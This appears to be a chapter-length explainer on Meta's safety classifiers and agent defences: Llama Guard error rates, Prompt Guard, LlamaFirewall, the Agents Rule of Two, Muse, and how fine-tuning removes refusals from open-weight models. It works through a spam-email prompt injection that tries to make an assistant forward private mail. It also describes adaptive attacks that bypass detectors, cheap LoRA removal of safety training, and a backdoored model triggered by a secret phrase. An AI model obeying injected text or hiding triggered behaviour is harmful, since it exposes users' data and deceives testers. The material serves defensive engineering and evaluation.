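On English answers, Llama Guard 3's false positive rate was half of version 2's 8.1 percent. GPT-4, using the same list of categories, had a rate of 15.2 percent. The improvement over version 2 was less consistent in other languages, and Llama Guard 3 flagged a larger share of harmless messages than version 2 did in French, Portuguese and Spanish.

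Prompts with images are hard to check because the words alone may not make the request clear. Chi and colleagues give the example of "how do I buy this" beside a picture of several objects. They recommend checking the model's answer in such cases, since it usually shows which object the model took the question to be about.

Llama Guard 4 did better than Llama Guard 3 when Meta compared both on the new test, although its published detection rate is far lower than its predecessor's. It found 4 percentage points more of the unsafe English answers, and its false positive rate was 3 points lower. That puts Llama Guard 3's detection rate at only about 65 percent on the new test, compared with 93 percent on the old one. The new test uses different material, and its averages give each harm category equal weight. Because the same classifier's results differed by 28 points between the two tests, a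 developer can't treat any published detection rate as a forecast for a new application.

### One million answers

Even a low false positive rate causes many mistakes when unsafe messages are rare. Suppose an application produces one million answers, of which 1 percent are unsafe. Llama Guard 3 checks them all, with the 93.1 percent detection rate and 4 percent false positive rate that Meta published for English answers:

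unsafe answers blocked = 10,000 × 0.931 = 9,310

harmless answers blocked = 990,000 × 0.04 = 39,600

harmless share of all blocked answers = 39,600 ÷ 48,910 ≈ 81 percent

About four out of five blocked answers would be harmless. On Meta's test, only about one in twenty flagged answers was harmless, because the test contained far more unsafe material. The published precision, detection rate and false positive rate imply that about 43 percent of the test answers were unsafe. A test needs many unsafe examples to measure detection, but this makes precision higher on the test than it would be in ordinary use.

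A different threshold changes the balance. The rates for the higher and lower thresholds here are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the effect.

| Setting | Detection rate | False positive rate | Unsafe answers missed | Harmless answers blocked | Harmless share of blocked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 93.1% | 4% | 690 | 39,600 | 81% |
| Higher threshold (assumed) | 70% | 0.5% | 3,000 | 4,950 | 41% |
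| Lower threshold (assumed) | 98% | 10% | 200 | 99,000 | 91% |

The higher threshold blocks almost 35,000 fewer harmless answers than the lower one but lets through more than four times as many unsafe answers. That might be acceptable for a tool that searches a company's manuals, but not for a children's chatbot. For at least half of the blocks to be correct without lowering the detection rate, the developer would need a false positive rate below about 0.94 percent.

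The share of blocked answers that are harmless also depends on the users. If 10 percent of all answers were unsafe, only about 28 percent of the blocked answers would be harmless at the published rates.

### The effect on Llama 3

Llama 3 already refuses many harmful requests, so the useful question for a developer is how much Llama Guard adds. Meta ran Llama Guard 3 with the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 and found that it reduced violations by an average of 65 percent across its benchmarks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the changes for English:

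| Material checked | Change in violations | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | −76% | +95% |
| Answers only | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

These are relative changes. If Llama 3 alone wrongly refused 3 percent of harmless requests, checking both prompts and answers would raise that to about 6 percent.

Checking answers gave almost the same protection as checking prompts, with far fewer extra refusals. A suspicious prompt may get a safe answer, which an answer check lets through. But a prompt check stops a bad request before the main model processes it.

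With the second check added, 14 percent of violations remained, more than the 6 percent or so (0.24 × 0.25) that would remain if the two checks made independent mistakes. The same classifier runs both checks, so a request that gets past it once is probably more likely to get past it again.

In the other seven languages, using both checks reduced violations by 48 percent (Italian) to 77 percent (German) and increased false refusals by 27 to 62 percent.

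Meta also broke down the English results by harm. With both checks, no violations remained in the test for defamation, elections, intellectual property, non-violent crimes or sexual content. Violations fell by only about 60 percent for child sexual exploitation, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. The number for indiscriminate weapons did not change, which could mean that the classifier missed every violation or that Llama 3 had none to begin with.

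The number of violations behind these percentages was probably small. For example, the three reductions for hate are 36, 82 and 91 percent, which match eliminating 4, 9 and 10 out of 11 violations. A few answers could have changed such a figure considerably, so small differences between categories mean little.

Wan and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they tested Llama Guard 3 on CyberSecEval's requests for help with cyberattacks. It cut violations by about half when it checked both prompts and answers, with a false refusal rate of 10 percent. When it checked only answers, the false refusal rate was 2 percent.

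### Independent tests

Outside tests mostly rank Llama Guard below newer open classifiers. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compared them on six sets of English prompts, and *RealGuard* (2026) on five sets of answers. The scores are average F1 out of 100, with the *RealGuard* average weighted by the size of each set. WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI and Qwen3Guard from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3Guard has a strict and a looser setting, and the scores here are for the strict one.

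| Classifier | Parameters | Prompts, *OpenGuardrails* | Answers, *RealGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 76.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 72.4 | 64.4 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 83.6 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 82.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 83.9 | 81.3 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard model beat Llama Guard 4, which has twenty times as many parameters. Both papers introduce competing classifiers, but the researchers did not make WildGuard or Qwen3Guard and had no obvious reason to favour either over Llama Guard.

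The gap may still overstate how much harmful material Llama Guard misses. On HarmBench, where the material is plainly harmful, Llama Guard 3 scored 84.8 and the large Qwen3Guard 87.1. On SafeRLHF, the scores were 44.9 and 70.9. If a test labels something unsafe that Llama Guard's categories allow, the classifier is marked wrong for applying its own policy correctly. Some competing models may also have had an advantage because the test data resembled their training data. WildGuard, for instance, was trained on data from the same project that produced one of the tests.

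*OpenGuardrails* reports that Llama Guard 4 scored lower than version 3 on all six sets of prompts, but Meta found that version 4 matched or exceeded version 3 overall. A developer who already uses version 3 has good reason to test both before switching.

#### Harmless requests

Mozilla.ai tested Llama Guard 3 on two collections of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The model wrongly flagged 2.8 percent of those in XSTest, which had earlier revealed Llama 2-Chat's excessive refusals, and 12.6 percent of those in OR-Bench. Such prompts are rarer in ordinary use than in these tests, but flagging them causes problems for users such as crime novelists and poison control centres.

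#### Other languages

*Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) tested Llama Guard 3 on 100 simple harmful prompts in six languages. If the reported scores are F1, the 8-billion-parameter version detected 98 of the prompts in English, 91 in Bengali and 90 in Chinese, while the 1-billion-parameter version detected 98 in English but only 61 in Bengali. Meta doesn't list Bengali or Chinese as supported languages. The prompts were all harmful and very direct, so the test can't measure false positives and probably makes detection look easier than it is.

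#### Unfamiliar and disguised requests

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, and all of them did worse on newly written prompts than on published ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or ordinary business. A classifier may have learned the wording of public benchmarks without learning to recognise the same harm in other words.

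An attacker can also target the classifier, since its weights are public too. Chi and colleagues found that specially constructed text or images could often make Llama Guard 3 Vision classify a harmful prompt as safe. Attackers who controlled only the prompt had more trouble getting a harmful answer past it. The researchers recommended checking both prompts and answers, and warned that no available method makes a classifier completely resistant to such attacks. Meta publishes a separate detector for prompt injection and jailbreaks.

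### Choosing categories and testing before launch

Most public chatbots should start with all the harm categories that apply to them, then change those that conflict with the product's purpose. Child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons should stay on, since almost no product has a legitimate use for such answers. Several others need more thought:

- **Specialised advice:** A bank's chatbot has to discuss money and a clinic's has to discuss medicine. Either may need to rewrite this category or replace it with its own rules.
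- **Non-violent crimes:** A security company may need to allow some discussion of hacking while still blocking fraud.
- **Sexual content:** A publisher of adult fiction might remove this category but keep the ones for sex crimes and child exploitation.
- **Code interpreter abuse:** This is worth including if the model can run code, and unnecessary if it can't.
- **Defamation, intellectual property and elections:** Correct verdicts may depend on current facts that the classifier doesn't have. Meta recommends more complex systems for products where these harms are a serious concern.

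Self-harm needs its own response as well as its own category, because a person in distress gets no help if the application only blocks their message. The developer can instead use Llama Guard's verdict to show a prepared message with crisis line details. Relying on the answer check alone would be a mistake, because it reduced self-harm violations by only 31 percent in Meta's English test.

After editing the list, the developer should test the model with messages from every category, including the deleted ones. Chi and colleagues trained Llama Guard 3 Vision on examples where categories the message didn't violate were left off the list. They don't mention using examples where a violated category was left off and the verdict changed to "safe", as was done for the first version. The model might therefore keep flagging a harm after the developer has removed its category.

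Detection and false positives need separate test sets. If 1 percent of messages are unsafe, a random sample of 1,000 will contain only about ten unsafe ones, too few to measure detection. The developer can instead collect or write harmful examples for each category and language, including disguised requests. For false positives, the best test set is a large sample of real messages that users send and receive, labelled by people according to the product's own policy.

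If the classifier wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 harmless answers, its estimated false positive rate is 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. Over a million mostly harmless answers, that range means roughly 5,000 to 18,000 wrongful blocks, so a busy service needs a larger sample to estimate the rate.

The developer should then run the whole application with no classifier, with a check on prompts, with a check on answers, and with both. Comparing violations and false refusals across the four runs shows what each check adds to the refusals already built into the main model. Time and computing power matter too, since using both checks means running a second language model twice for every exchange. Meta also offers a compressed version of Llama Guard 3 that is about 40 percent smaller. Its detection rate on English answers was 92.5 percent, compared with 93.1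 percent for the full version, and its false positive rate was the same.

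## Protecting applications against prompt injection and unsafe code

Suppose a developer builds an email assistant on Llama that can read the user's mailbox, summarise new messages and send replies. The user asks for a summary of the unread mail, which includes a spam message telling the assistant to gather the mailbox's private messages and forward them to an address the spammer supplies. The model receives the request and the emails as one text and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from the spammer's. If it follows the spammer's, it forwards the private messages before the user has read the summary. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes much the same attack on a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot.

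Llama Guard could easily miss this attack because its categories cover harmful subjects such as violent crime and hate, and forwarding a few emails isn't one of them. Even the privacy category fits poorly, because people forward private messages all the time. The line is an attack only because a stranger typed it rather than the user. Sahana Chennabasappa, a security engineer at Meta, said in Help Net Security's *LlamaFirewall* that the industry had mostly limited itself to moderating content, which did not address prompt injection or insecure code.

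Purple Llama also paid little attention to prompt injection at first. Willison complained that Meta barely mentioned the problem and described it wrongly, and thought it mattered far more than the two subjects CyberSecEval then covered. Willison guessed that Meta had written so little because its researchers, "like the rest of us", had no idea how to fix it. Meta largely agreed in October 2025, when it called prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs". By then, it had added prompt injection to CyberSecEval and published several tools for developers.

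### Code Shield

Code Shield, released with Llama 3 in April 2024, addresses the risk that a coding assistant may write insecure code even when no one has tampered with its instructions. It searches the code for risky patterns without running it, much as the Insecure Code Detector does when CyberSecEval scores a model. Code Shield runs this check in a working application to stop insecure code.

One unsafe coding pattern is building a database query by pasting in whatever the user typed, which leaves the program open to SQL injection. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, Code Shield holds such code back until the agent has fixed it and the new version passes the check.

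According to Learnopoly's *META AI OPEN-SOURCE LLAMAFIREWALL*, Code Shield has 96 percent precision and 79 percent recall, the same as the Insecure Code Detector. Developers should therefore expect it to miss some insecure code.

### Prompt Guard

Meta released the first Prompt Guard in July 2024, with Llama 3.1. Like Llama Guard, it is a classifier, but it flags text that resembles an attempt to take control of a model, regardless of topic. The larger version of Prompt Guard 2, released in April 2025, has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 3, so an application can run it on every message without much delay.

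Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes a model that labels text "benign" or "malicious". Developers can pass in text without a list of categories or any special formatting. Meta dropped the separate label for injections that the first version had. Developers can also read the score behind the label. In Meta's example, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001, and a dangerous request that begins by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions scores 1.000. Meta trained the 86-million-parameter version on attacks in English and other languages. A 22-million-parameter version suits cheaper hardware and English text, but stops slightly fewer attacks.

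Meta set the threshold so that Prompt Guard 2 flagged 1 percent of harmless texts, and at that setting it detected 97.5 percent of the attacks in a private test set. Long texts are harder. Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens at a time, a few hundred words, so Meta advises developers to cut anything longer into segments and check them all. An email of 3,000 tokens makes six segments. If each harmless segment has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

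1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.059, or about 6 percent

An email assistant could leave a flagged message out of its summary and tell the user. If it silently dropped every flagged message, it would soon lose an important one. Meta also recommends fine-tuning Prompt Guard on examples from the application, since an ordinary email to a software company may be full of commands.

Outside researchers found a way to bypass Prompt Guard 1 soon after its release. Researchers later defeated similar detectors with adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. A developer can still use Prompt Guard to stop common attacks with little compute, but shouldn't give an assistant more power because it is in place.

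### LlamaFirewall

In April 2025 Meta combined these tools in LlamaFirewall, a system that developers can put around an agent. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe it as a final layer of defence. It includes Prompt Guard 2, Code Shield and a new component, AlignmentCheck. Developers can add their own checks by writing a search pattern or a language model prompt. The system works with open and hosted models, and its code is free for projects with up to 700 million monthly users.

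AlignmentCheck doesn't try to recognise an attack by its wording. It uses a large language model, Llama 4 Maverick in Meta's tests, to compare the agent's reasoning and planned actions with what the user asked for. If they have drifted apart, LlamaFirewall stops the agent. Vaughan (2026), in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, sets out the order of the checks, which would treat the spam email as follows:

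1. The assistant fetches the unread mail, and Prompt Guard 2 checks each message before the model reads it. If it labels the spam malicious, LlamaFirewall blocks the message and reports it.
2. If Prompt Guard 2 misses the attack, the model reads the spam and may plan to collect the private messages and send them off. AlignmentCheck compares this plan with the user's request for a summary. Sending mail to a stranger is no part of a summary, so LlamaFirewall should stop the agent before it uses the email tool.
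3. Code Shield examines any code involved. This attack contains none, so Code Shield has nothing to do.

Code Shield might not help even if the spammer had asked the assistant to write a program that exports the mailbox, because such a program can send the data to the wrong person without containing any insecure patterns.

This attack is easy for AlignmentCheck to detect because the user's request was narrow. If the user had written "deal with my email", forwarding some messages could plausibly have been part of the task. AlignmentCheck also takes much more computation than Prompt Guard, since a large model has to review the agent's work while the agent is running. On another private test set, it detected 83 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.5 percent of harmless cases. Chennabasappa and colleagues called it "still experimental".

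Before AlignmentCheck, *The Task Shield* (2024) proposed a similar defense that checks whether each instruction an agent follows serves the user's goals. The paper warned that the check works less well when run by a weak language model, and that adaptive attacks could get past it. Both warnings apply to AlignmentCheck, which also depends on a language model.

#### Results on AgentDojo

Meta tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated settings such as banking and travel booking. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising a bill, with an attacker's goal, such as sending money to a stranger. *AgentDojo* (2024) defines the attack success rate as the share of these pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Meta ran the tests with ten language models as the agent. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives the results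 for each component.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.5% | 57% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 84% |
| Both | 1.75% | 90% |

AlignmentCheck stopped most of the attacks, but adding Prompt Guard 2 still removed about 40 percent of those that remained. If the two had made independent mistakes, the combined rate would have been 7.5 × 2.9 ÷ 17.6, or about 1.2 percent, which is not far from the actual 1.75 percent. By contrast, running Llama Guard on prompts and then on answers left more than double the violations expected from independent checks. Two different kinds of check seem to catch more of each other's misses than one classifier used twice.

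The protection reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. Prompt Guard 2 alone made little difference, but with both components the agents completed only 42.7 percent of the users' tasks, a drop that Learnopoly calls modest. The agents must therefore have been failing at most of the rest even without a defence. This loss still has to be reported alongside the attack success rate. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that a defence can lower attack success by refusing everything, which leaves the user's own task undone.

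Meta also published a lower attack success rate for Prompt Guard 2 in a comparison with rival detectors. Prompt Guard 2 let 3.3 percent of attacks succeed, while the best rival let 13.7 percent succeed. The detection threshold probably differed between Meta's two tests, so a developer who wants the lower rate may have to accept more false alarms.

Even a 1.75 percent success rate is useful to an attacker who can send email in bulk. If that rate held for real mailboxes, an attacker who emailed 10,000 users of the protected assistant would succeed with about 175 of them.

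*Indirect Prompt Injections* tested two simple filters, one on what an agent sends to its tools and one on what comes back. The filters cut attack success to zero, or to the lowest rate of any defence compared, on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. The researchers found bugs and faulty measures of success in the benchmarks and concluded that the benchmarks needed work. A good score on a test that a simple filter can nearly solve is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker.

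AgentDojo's original attacks also use fixed wording. When Meta tested its hosted model Muse Spark in 2026, it replaced them with a program adapted from GOAT that rewrites its attack after each failure. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says this program always outperformed fixed attacks. It succeeded against Muse Spark in 11.7 percent of cases with one attempt and 33.2 percent with five, compared with 0.2 and 0.7 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These results are for models without a filter, so they aren't directly comparable with LlamaFirewall's. But they suggest that LlamaFirewall would score worse against an attacker who adapts, and that a developer may gain as much from choosing a resistant model as from adding filters.

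#### Training the model to resist

Meta has also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to resist prompt injection and published the result as Meta SecAlign 8B. Meta reports that the success rate of a set of attacks based on the AlpacaFarm benchmark fell from 68.3 percent to 0. Scores for general knowledge hardly changed, but the score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, dropped from 79.1 to 74.5 percent. Some loss on IFEval is unsurprising because the model has learned to ignore certain instructions.

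Open weights are less of a problem for this kind of protection than for refusals. Someone who wants to write fraudulent emails with Llama will want to remove its safety training, but the owner of an email assistant wants it to resist spammers and has no reason to remove its protections. A spammer can't change the owner's copy, though they can download the same model and filters and practise on them.

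### The Agents Rule of Two

On October 31, 2025, Meta published design advice that assumes some attacks will get through. It named two influences, a security rule from Google's Chromium browser project and Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's version lists three properties:

- The agent can process untrustworthy input, such as email from strangers.
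- It can use private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta wrote that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in any one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three, the agent should not work on its own, and either a person has to approve its actions or the developer needs another reliable way to check them.

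The attack on the email assistant needs all three conditions: the spam is untrustworthy input, the mailbox is private, and the assistant can send its contents to others. Removing or restricting any one of them stops the attack, and Meta gives an example of each choice for Email-Bot and for another hypothetical agent.

| What the developer restricts | Email-Bot | Another agent |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | Reads mail only from trusted senders | A coding agent on company systems reads only material from approved authors |
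| Private data and sensitive systems | Works in a test environment with no real mailbox | A web research assistant uses a browser with no saved logins |
| Actions and communication | Writes only to trusted people, or after a person has checked the draft | A travel assistant asks before it books or pays |

An agent's permissions can also change partway through a session. It might search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal files. The developer has to make the switch one-way, because the agent may already have read an injected instruction and would follow it as soon as it could send data again.

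The rule's advantage is that it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack. Even if Prompt Guard mislabels the spam and the model follows its instructions, an assistant that can't write to strangers can't forward the mailbox to one. In *Agents Rule of Two*, the security researcher mbgsec (2025) welcomed the advice ("Hard boundaries becoming popular!") and recalled that only months earlier AI companies had been suggesting that prompt injection could be fixed.

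Each restriction also makes the agent less useful. A salesperson needs an assistant that reads mail from strangers, and any email assistant needs access to the mailbox, so most will probably end up asking the user for approval. Approval protects users only if they read what they approve. Meta gives the example of someone who blindly confirms a warning, and it accepts that approval suits background tasks badly. It hopes that oversight agents and LlamaFirewall will eventually do some of the approving. The protection would then depend again on a model's judgment, which the rule was meant to avoid.

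The rule also does not prevent smaller harms. The web research assistant has no private data to leak, but a hidden instruction could still make it fill in forms with junk or give its user a false answer. Meta says developers need other protections against these harms and against an agent's ordinary mistakes, and should still give each agent only the access it needs.

### The Muse agent

Meta had to apply such advice to its own product when it launched Muse, a personal agent that runs on a Muse Spark model, on September 8, 2026. Muse can read its user's email, use their accounts, send messages and buy things. It has all three properties by design, so it needs supervision under the Rule of Two.

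Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, writes that Meta trained the model to be aware of prompt injection but designed the system on the assumption that an attacker might already have misled it. Each user's Muse has its own virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in Meta's data centres. The agent runs in a closed-off part of it, and the security services run outside that part, where the agent can't alter them. If the spam email reached Muse, it would meet several protections:

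- Separate models and classifiers check what goes into the main model and what comes out, partly to detect prompt injection.
- Muse can use the person's passwords and payment details but can't see them, so it has none to give away.
- A second agent, Sentinel, has to approve everything that Muse sends to the internet.
- Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), and keeps a full record of what it has done.

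SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Sentinel first looks for an existing policy that allows an action, and prompts the user only if it finds none. This spares the user a stream of requests they would stop reading, but an overly broad policy could let an attack through unnoticed.

The design matches the Rule of Two fairly closely and is much stricter than a classifier alone. Mathrubhumi reported that prompt injections occasionally got past the guardrails in tests before launch. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta also fixed a virtual machine isolation flaw just before launch that could have given a Muse user access to sensitive internal Meta databases.

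More flaws emerged within three weeks. On September 21, the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed one in the Mac app that let malicious software already on the computer take over a user's Muse session. Columbus (2026) reported in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Meta fixed it within a day. By then, people had downloaded Muse 2.5 million times. Another outside researcher used Meta's bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, to report one that could have exposed a user's virtual machine. Deccan Chronicle reported this on September 27 in *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026).

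Wardle's attack did not need hidden instructions in an email. Sentinel and the approval requests are only as secure as the ordinary software around them. Meta controls that software and can fix it for everyone, whereas a developer who builds an agent from a downloaded Llama and LlamaFirewall has to find and install the fixes. Meta also pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one Muse user, which gives skilled attackers a reason to report what they find.

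Users also have to trust Meta not to look inside their virtual machines. Its policies forbid staff from doing so, but a Meta vice president told Wired that the company technically could. Meta has promised to release a version later in 2026 that encrypts the machine with a key only the user holds.

### Whether Meta still uses its open tools

In April 2025, Chennabasappa and colleagues wrote that Meta used LlamaFirewall in production. Meta recommended LlamaFirewall again that October alongside the Rule of Two, as well as Prompt Guard, Code Shield and Llama Guard. It still offered Prompt Guard 2 to developers in August 2026. It is unclear whether the classifiers in Muse are versions of Prompt Guard or whether Muse runs any of LlamaFirewall's code.

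Some of the people behind the tools moved to the new work. Cyrus Nikolaidis, who worked on both Prompt Guard and LlamaFirewall, joined Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025 and helped plan and build the monitoring for Muse Spark, according to the researcher's own website (Nikolaidis). Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reported that Meta was also hiring three founders of Virtue AI, which makes guardrails and automated red teaming for businesses.

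Developers who use Meta's newest hosted models still have to build some of the protection themselves. Meta trained Muse Wonder, launched in October 2026, to check with users before important actions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta also recommends that a person confirm anything irreversible.

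## Testing a model that others can change

Meta fixed the flaw in Muse's Mac app within a day because it controls the software. If someone finds an equally serious flaw in a Llama model, Meta can publish a better version, but it can't replace the copies people already have or stop them from training those copies further. A red team can therefore promise less about a downloadable model than about a hosted one.

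### Four promises

A red team might make four statements about a model it has tested. How far each one holds depends on whether people use the model on its maker's service, run an unchanged copy, or run a fine-tuned copy.

| Statement | Hosted model | Unchanged download | Fine-tuned download |
|---|---|---|---|
| This version refuses these prompts at this rate | Yes, until the operator changes something | Yes, with the same instructions and settings | No, it needs a new test |
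| A filter stands in front of it | Yes, if the operator runs one | Only if the user adds one | Only if the user adds one |
| Newly found faults will be fixed for all users | Yes, if the operator can find a fix | No, users have to switch to a new version | No, users also have to redo their fine-tuning |
| The model cannot do a given dangerous task | As far as testers tried with the service's tools | As far as testers tried with any tools a user might add | Only if testers also trained it for the task and it still failed |

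A refusal rate applies only to the weights and settings that were tested. The operator of a hosted model can keep both the same, and can repeat the test if it changes either. Someone who downloads the model and leaves the weights unchanged may still use a different system prompt, which alone can change the rate a great deal, as it did for Llama 2-Chat on XSTest. Fine-tuning changes the weights too, so only a new test can measure the rate.

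Users of a hosted model can't switch off its operator's filter, but when people download a Llama model, Meta can only publish Llama Guard and recommend that they use it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which offers tests for open models stripped of their safeguards, points out that nobody can control the inputs and outputs of a model that a malicious user runs directly. A developer who uses a separate filter is better protected, because fine-tuning the main model leaves the filter intact, and it can still catch some of the harmful answers that a weakened model gives.

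When an operator fixes a hosted model, every user gets the fix at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) advises testers to take particular care about publishing weaknesses in open-weight models, which "cannot be centrally patched". Attackers will keep the old version, and developers have to hear about the fixed one and install it. Developers who fine-tuned their copy also have to repeat the fine-tuning on the fixed version and test the result.

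The statement about a dangerous task concerns what the model can do, whether or not it would refuse. An operator decides which tools a hosted model can use and can withdraw the model if the testers are wrong. People who download a model choose their own tools, and better tools can make it far more capable, as Naptime showed. Fine-tuning may also add ability. Testers can therefore make this statement about a fine-tuned download only after training the model for the task about as intensively as a capable attacker would. The effort is worthwhile because the statement, unlike a filter, doesn't depend on the user's cooperation.

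### How easily refusals disappear

Three months after Llama 2 came out, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone the safety training in all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, using one graphics processor and less than $200. Meta had spent months on the red teaming and training that made the models refuse harmful requests. The modified 70-billion-parameter version refused only about 1 percent of requests in two sets of harmful prompts and did as well as before on two tests of general ability.

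In the same month, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) also looked at developers who mean no harm. The researchers wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta or OpenAI prohibits. They used these to test the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat before and after further training on different kinds of material. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share with the worst score.

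| Training material | Worst-scoring answers before | Worst-scoring answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Small set of harmful examples | 0.3% | 80% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

The last three are popular datasets that developers use to make a model more helpful, and Qi and colleagues followed the officially recommended settings for training on them. A bank that fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat to write better customer letters could therefore weaken the model's refusals without noticing. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning may make a model forget part of its earlier training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were among the categories where refusals weakened most.

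Developers can limit the damage from fine-tuning by mixing safety examples into the training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca data, the share of worst-scoring answers rose from 5.5 percent to 32 percent, but only to about 20 percent when they added safety examples. The developer would therefore still need to test the new model and put a filter around it.

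GPT-3.5 Turbo is a hosted model, but OpenAI let customers fine-tune it through its API. Qi and colleagues used that service to remove most of the model's refusals for less than 20 cents. A hosted model that customers can fine-tune therefore has some of the same weakness as a model they can download, although the operator can inspect the training data and close accounts.

Testing a fine-tuned model may also miss a deliberate change. The researchers made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the worst kind of answer to only 4.2 percent of their requests, but to 63.3 percent when the requests included a secret phrase. A developer who downloads a stranger's altered Llama could run a long safety test without ever typing the phrase.

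These experiments measured only whether a model would answer harmful requests. A model that answers every question about nerve agents may still give wrong answers, because removing its refusals doesn't add chemistry it never learned. To find out how dangerous an altered copy could be, testers have to remove the refusals themselves and then measure what the model can do.

### Meta's rules for testing open weights

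For Llama 3, Meta's phishing test and its study with human participants both used versions of the model that would not refuse. But *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reported in July 2025 that Meta generally did not publish numerical estimates of dangerous abilities for its Llama models. It also found no public sign that the leading developers of open models were thoroughly testing them with the safeguards removed.

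The April 2026 version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* matches the tests to the planned release. For a closed service, Meta assumes that attackers have API access and use the best known jailbreaks. For open weights, or an API that allows fine-tuning, it assumes that attackers can also train the model further. If Meta is considering releasing the weights, its testers have to train the model in the dangerous field, for instance on hacking tasks, to estimate the upper limit of its ability.

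The framework also sets out how to get the best performance from the model:

- Testers may train a version that never refuses, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability.
- For tasks that the model carries out as an agent, they give it suitable software and let it work until its results stop improving or it runs out of room for text.
- They read the records of its attempts to see whether it failed for a trivial reason that an attacker could easily fix.

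These rules address much of Project Zero's criticism of CyberSecEval 2. Meta's new cybersecurity tests start with simple challenges, such as breaking into one vulnerable machine. A model that solves at least 75 percent of the challenges in any category within ten attempts moves on to harder ones, such as attacking a defended network of several machines.

Training a model in the dangerous field gives only a lower bound on how capable others could make it. If a model scores 60 percent after Meta's training, someone with better data might get it to 70. How close the estimate comes to the model's upper limit depends on the data, money and skill that went into the training, so a reader needs to know all three to judge it.

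For biological and chemical risks, the framework's example of an acceptable safeguard is a model that refuses or otherwise responds safely to at least 80 percent of dangerous test questions, and at least 40 percent under typical attacks. Such a score is useful evidence for a hosted model but could be badly misleading for open weights, because Lermen and colleagues undid Llama 2-Chat's safety training with further training for under $200. Meta's own rule is that safeguards must withstand the attackers expected for each kind of release, so testers should measure refusals again after further training.

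### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to find out whether attackers could fine-tune the model to the level of ability it calls High, at which the model would, for example, give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It also wanted to find out whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

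Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe the test. They argued that earlier developers, Meta among them, had judged the risk of open models by how often the released version refused, even though a determined attacker would change that version. Their own work went roughly as follows:

1. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.
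2. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general ability hardly changed.
3. For biology, they trained it further on specialist material and on using a web browser.
4. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, with a command line and a browser.
5. They compared the results with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

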